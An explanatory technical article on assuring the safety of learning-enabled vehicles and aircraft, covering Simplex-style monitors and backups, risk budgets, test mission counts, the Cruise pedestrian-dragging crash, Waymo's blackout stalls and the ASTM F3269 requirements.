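Each guarantee applies to the design in the theorem, which may differ from the one that is run. The tested version of UPSi, for example, contains simplifications that break its guarantee. SAFE-CHEM is not in the table because its backup has no safety proof.

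If the engineer retrains the main controller, the Simplex proof still holds, but the box of weights may need a new proof. With a calibrated detector, the engineer needs a new set of recorded faults after retraining the camera network, because the network then makes different errors, in different situations.

If the engineer adds a calibrated trigger to a Simplex check, the safety claim should assume a miss rate for the trigger no lower than its calibration supports.

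### A risk budget

A budget shows how much each part of the system contributes to the total risk. Suppose that:

- faults occur in 2% of missions
- the trigger misses 5% of faults
- it raises a false alarm in 10% of missions without a fault
- the backup fails once in 1,000 uses
- every missed fault ends badly.

In 100,000 missions, the expected numbers are:

| What happens | Missions | Bad outcomes |
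|---|---|---|
| Fault, missed | 100 | 100 |
| Fault, backup takes over | 1,900 | 1.9 |
| False alarm, backup takes over | 9,800 | 9.8 |
| No fault and no alarm | 88,200 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 111.7 |

The total risk is about 0.11% per mission, slightly above the claimed limit of one in 1,000. Missed faults account for 90% of that risk. If everything else stayed the same, the trigger could miss at most 4.4% of faults and still meet the limit.

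False alarms trigger the backup about five times as often as real faults do. This matters little while the backup is reliable. For example, a lower threshold might halve the miss rate to 2.5% but triple the false alarm rate to 30%, which would reduce bad outcomes from 112 to 81. But if the backup failed once in 100 uses, the same change would increase bad outcomes from 217 to 364. The engineer therefore has to know how reliable the backup is before choosing the threshold.

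If the backup drove all 100,000 missions and failed in one of every 1,000, there would be 100 bad outcomes, fewer than with the combined system. The main controller is therefore worth having only if it does the job better or faster than the backup.

These figures assume that the backup is equally reliable in all conditions. Suppose instead that most faults happen in rain, where the backup fails once in 20 uses. If it failed that often after every detected fault, those handovers would produce 95 bad outcomes instead of 1.9, and the total would rise to about 205. This problem could be hard to see in the service record at first, because 84% of handovers are false alarms, many of them in good weather.

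### How many missions to test

If the true risk of failure per mission is p, the chance of completing n missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, this falls to 5% after 2,995 missions, so about 3,000 missions without a failure support an upper limit of 0.1% on the risk per mission with 95% confidence. If one failure occurs, the engineer needs about 4,740 missions in total to support the same limit.

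A system that only just meets its limit will probably fail this test. The system in the budget, with a risk of 0.11%, has only a 3.5% chance of completing 2,995 missions without failure. A system with a risk of 0.01% has a 74% chance. To have a good chance of passing, a system needs to be about ten times as safe as the claim.

Testing the parts separately can save time. Ordinary operation would take about 25,600 missions to use the backup 2,995 times, but a test driver who triggers it 30 times a day needs about 100 days. The driver can also choose wet roads and worn tyres, where the backup is most likely to fail. Full missions are still necessary because separate tests can miss problems in how the parts work together, such as a handover at a bad moment.

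*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing near uncertainty limits, the edges of verified safe regions and the transitions between normal and degraded operation. Such tests find failures faster than random missions do. But they aren't a random sample of missions, so the engineer can't count them in the formula above.

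For very strict limits, no practical amount of testing is enough. According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about three billion hours without failure, or more than 300 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A proof can cover cases that nobody will test, provided its premises are true.

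### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath. Cruise later confirmed that the taxi had dragged her for about 20 feet (6 m).

After a collision, Cruise's software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 vehicles, explains that the software mistook this collision for a side impact and so chose to pull over. With the corrected software, the taxi would have stayed where it was.

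*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timeline from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi stood still for only about a twentieth of a second before it moved off, and it was already pulling over by the time remote staff connected. It reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against the pedestrian's legs. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m). A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't recognise that a person was trapped.

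Two of the premises above failed. Pulling over is safe from many states, but its recoverable set does not include states with a person under the car. The choice of fallback also relied on the object tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. Even after proving that pulling over was safe on a clear road, an engineer would still have had to show that the car could detect when the road was clear.

The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so testing whether each component worked as designed could have missed the problem. Koopman argues that the car had enough evidence of a collision with a pedestrian to require approval from remote staff before it moved again.

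Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that SAE J3016, the automotive document that defines the term, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The condition doesn't have to be the least risky option, and safety is outside the document's stated scope. An engineer who has shown that a car reaches a minimal risk condition still has to show that the condition is safe.

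### Hundreds of cars in doubt at once

Staying put would have been right for the Cruise taxi, but stopping can also do harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. When a car is unsure, it may ask a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that the car waits for an answer, which makes standing still the backup that its uncertainty triggers.

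The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The first few hours passed without notable problems. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive faster than remote staff could answer them, and some cars remained at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This total includes stops caused by traffic as well as stops at dark lights. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

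*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how disabled Waymo cars affected emergency services. One held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. A safety claim that counts only the car's own collisions would omit these delays.

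Such a backlog can develop quickly. Suppose 800 cars each need one answer an hour, and each answer takes a remote worker 30 seconds. That is 400 minutes of work per hour, which ten workers can manage with little waiting. Now suppose a power cut makes each car need an answer after every ten minutes of driving. The ten workers can still give only 1,200 answers an hour, or one per car every 40 minutes, so each car drives for ten minutes and then waits for about 30.

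The risk budget above can't reveal this problem because it treats each mission separately. The average number of handovers may be acceptable even if a power cut, a storm or a software update causes most of them in the same hour. Robotaxis can also block each other, as in the images from that day that Stanford CIS points to, so freeing one car may require moving another first.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That evidence from a small fleet did not carry over to a larger one, even though each car followed the same rule. An engineer wouldn't find this difference in fleet size by comparing the weather or the roads.

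Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. A useful test for any fleet that depends on remote help is to have every unit request it at once.

### What aviation guidance requires

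For aircraft, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21, sets requirements for systems that switch from an unverified main controller to a backup. ASTM, an international standards organisation, developed it with unmanned aircraft in mind. Among other things, the designer must:

- develop the monitor, the switch and the backup to the level of assurance that a safety assessment demands
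- work out where both the monitor and the backup are effective, and use the system only there
- measure and allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery
- give the backup only data that have passed validity checks
- detect and handle failures of the safety components themselves.

The system may operate only in conditions that both the monitor and the backup cover. Suppose a car's monitor works on dry roads by day and by night, and engineers have proved that its backup works on dry and wet roads, but only by day. The system may then operate only on dry roads by day.

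The ASTM standard recommends, but does not require, setting an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing frequent switching. It also advises against using a backup as a substitute for a well-designed main controller. It does require the monitor to detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state, and it gives no permitted miss rate. A designer whose calibrated trigger misses 5% of faults would therefore need to justify that rate separately.

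An ensemble's uncertainty score is also difficult to fit into this scheme. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) explains that the monitor and the backup need the same assurance level as the function they protect, even when that is the highest level. A score from unverified networks can reach the monitor only after checks on its range and its consistency with other data. Those checks can catch a missing or impossible value but may not catch a score that is low because all the networks make the same mistake.

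Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a cargo aircraft project at the German Aerospace Center in which the backup is to end the flight. The monitor triggers this if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over people. The aircraft may be lost, but the safety claim is about the people on the ground. European rules for this category of operation scale the requirements to each mission's risk, so a flight over empty land needs less evidence than one over a town.

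The ASTM requirements don't address a fleet in which hundreds of backups take over in the same hour. The standard is written for a single system and covers several together only if their outputs are independent.

### A claim that changes with the evidence

Zheng and colleagues propose a research agenda for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models of language, images or actions. They would place the model behind a Simplex switch with a verified backup, so that safety doesn't depend on proving the whole model correct. As uncertainty rises, the switch could first tighten the permitted operating conditions, then block individual actions, and finally hand over control to the backup.

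They treat thresholds calibrated by testing as evidence about how the system behaves, not as formal guarantees. Even the conformal bound of Sinha and colleagues needs such evidence to support its assumption about similarity.

The agenda identifies four open problems. One is turning requirements such as "keep a safe distance" into conditions that a computer can check. Another is ensuring that the system's description of its surroundings is accurate. If the description leaves out a pedestrian, later reasoning may be correct for the described scene but dangerous on the real road, much as it was for the Cruise taxi. Zheng and colleagues therefore want each component to pass on its output together with its uncertainty and the conditions under which the output is valid.

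The remaining problems are how to combine different kinds of evidence and how to keep a certificate valid as the system changes. Zheng and colleagues warn against merging proofs, test results and uncertainty estimates into a single confidence score. The risk budget above helps find the weakest part of the system, but readers can't tell from its total of 0.11% which inputs come from a proof and which from 59 recorded faults.

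They propose a continuous assurance case, which links each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions and changes as new evidence arrives. If a car gets new tyres, for example, the engineer would repeat the brake tests but could keep the camera calibration. The engineer could keep the braking proof after a change of camera network, but would need to collect new fault scores. A shift in operating conditions could invalidate the calibration behind the trigger even if the car was still safe. The engineer would then have to withdraw the claimed miss rate until new data supported it.
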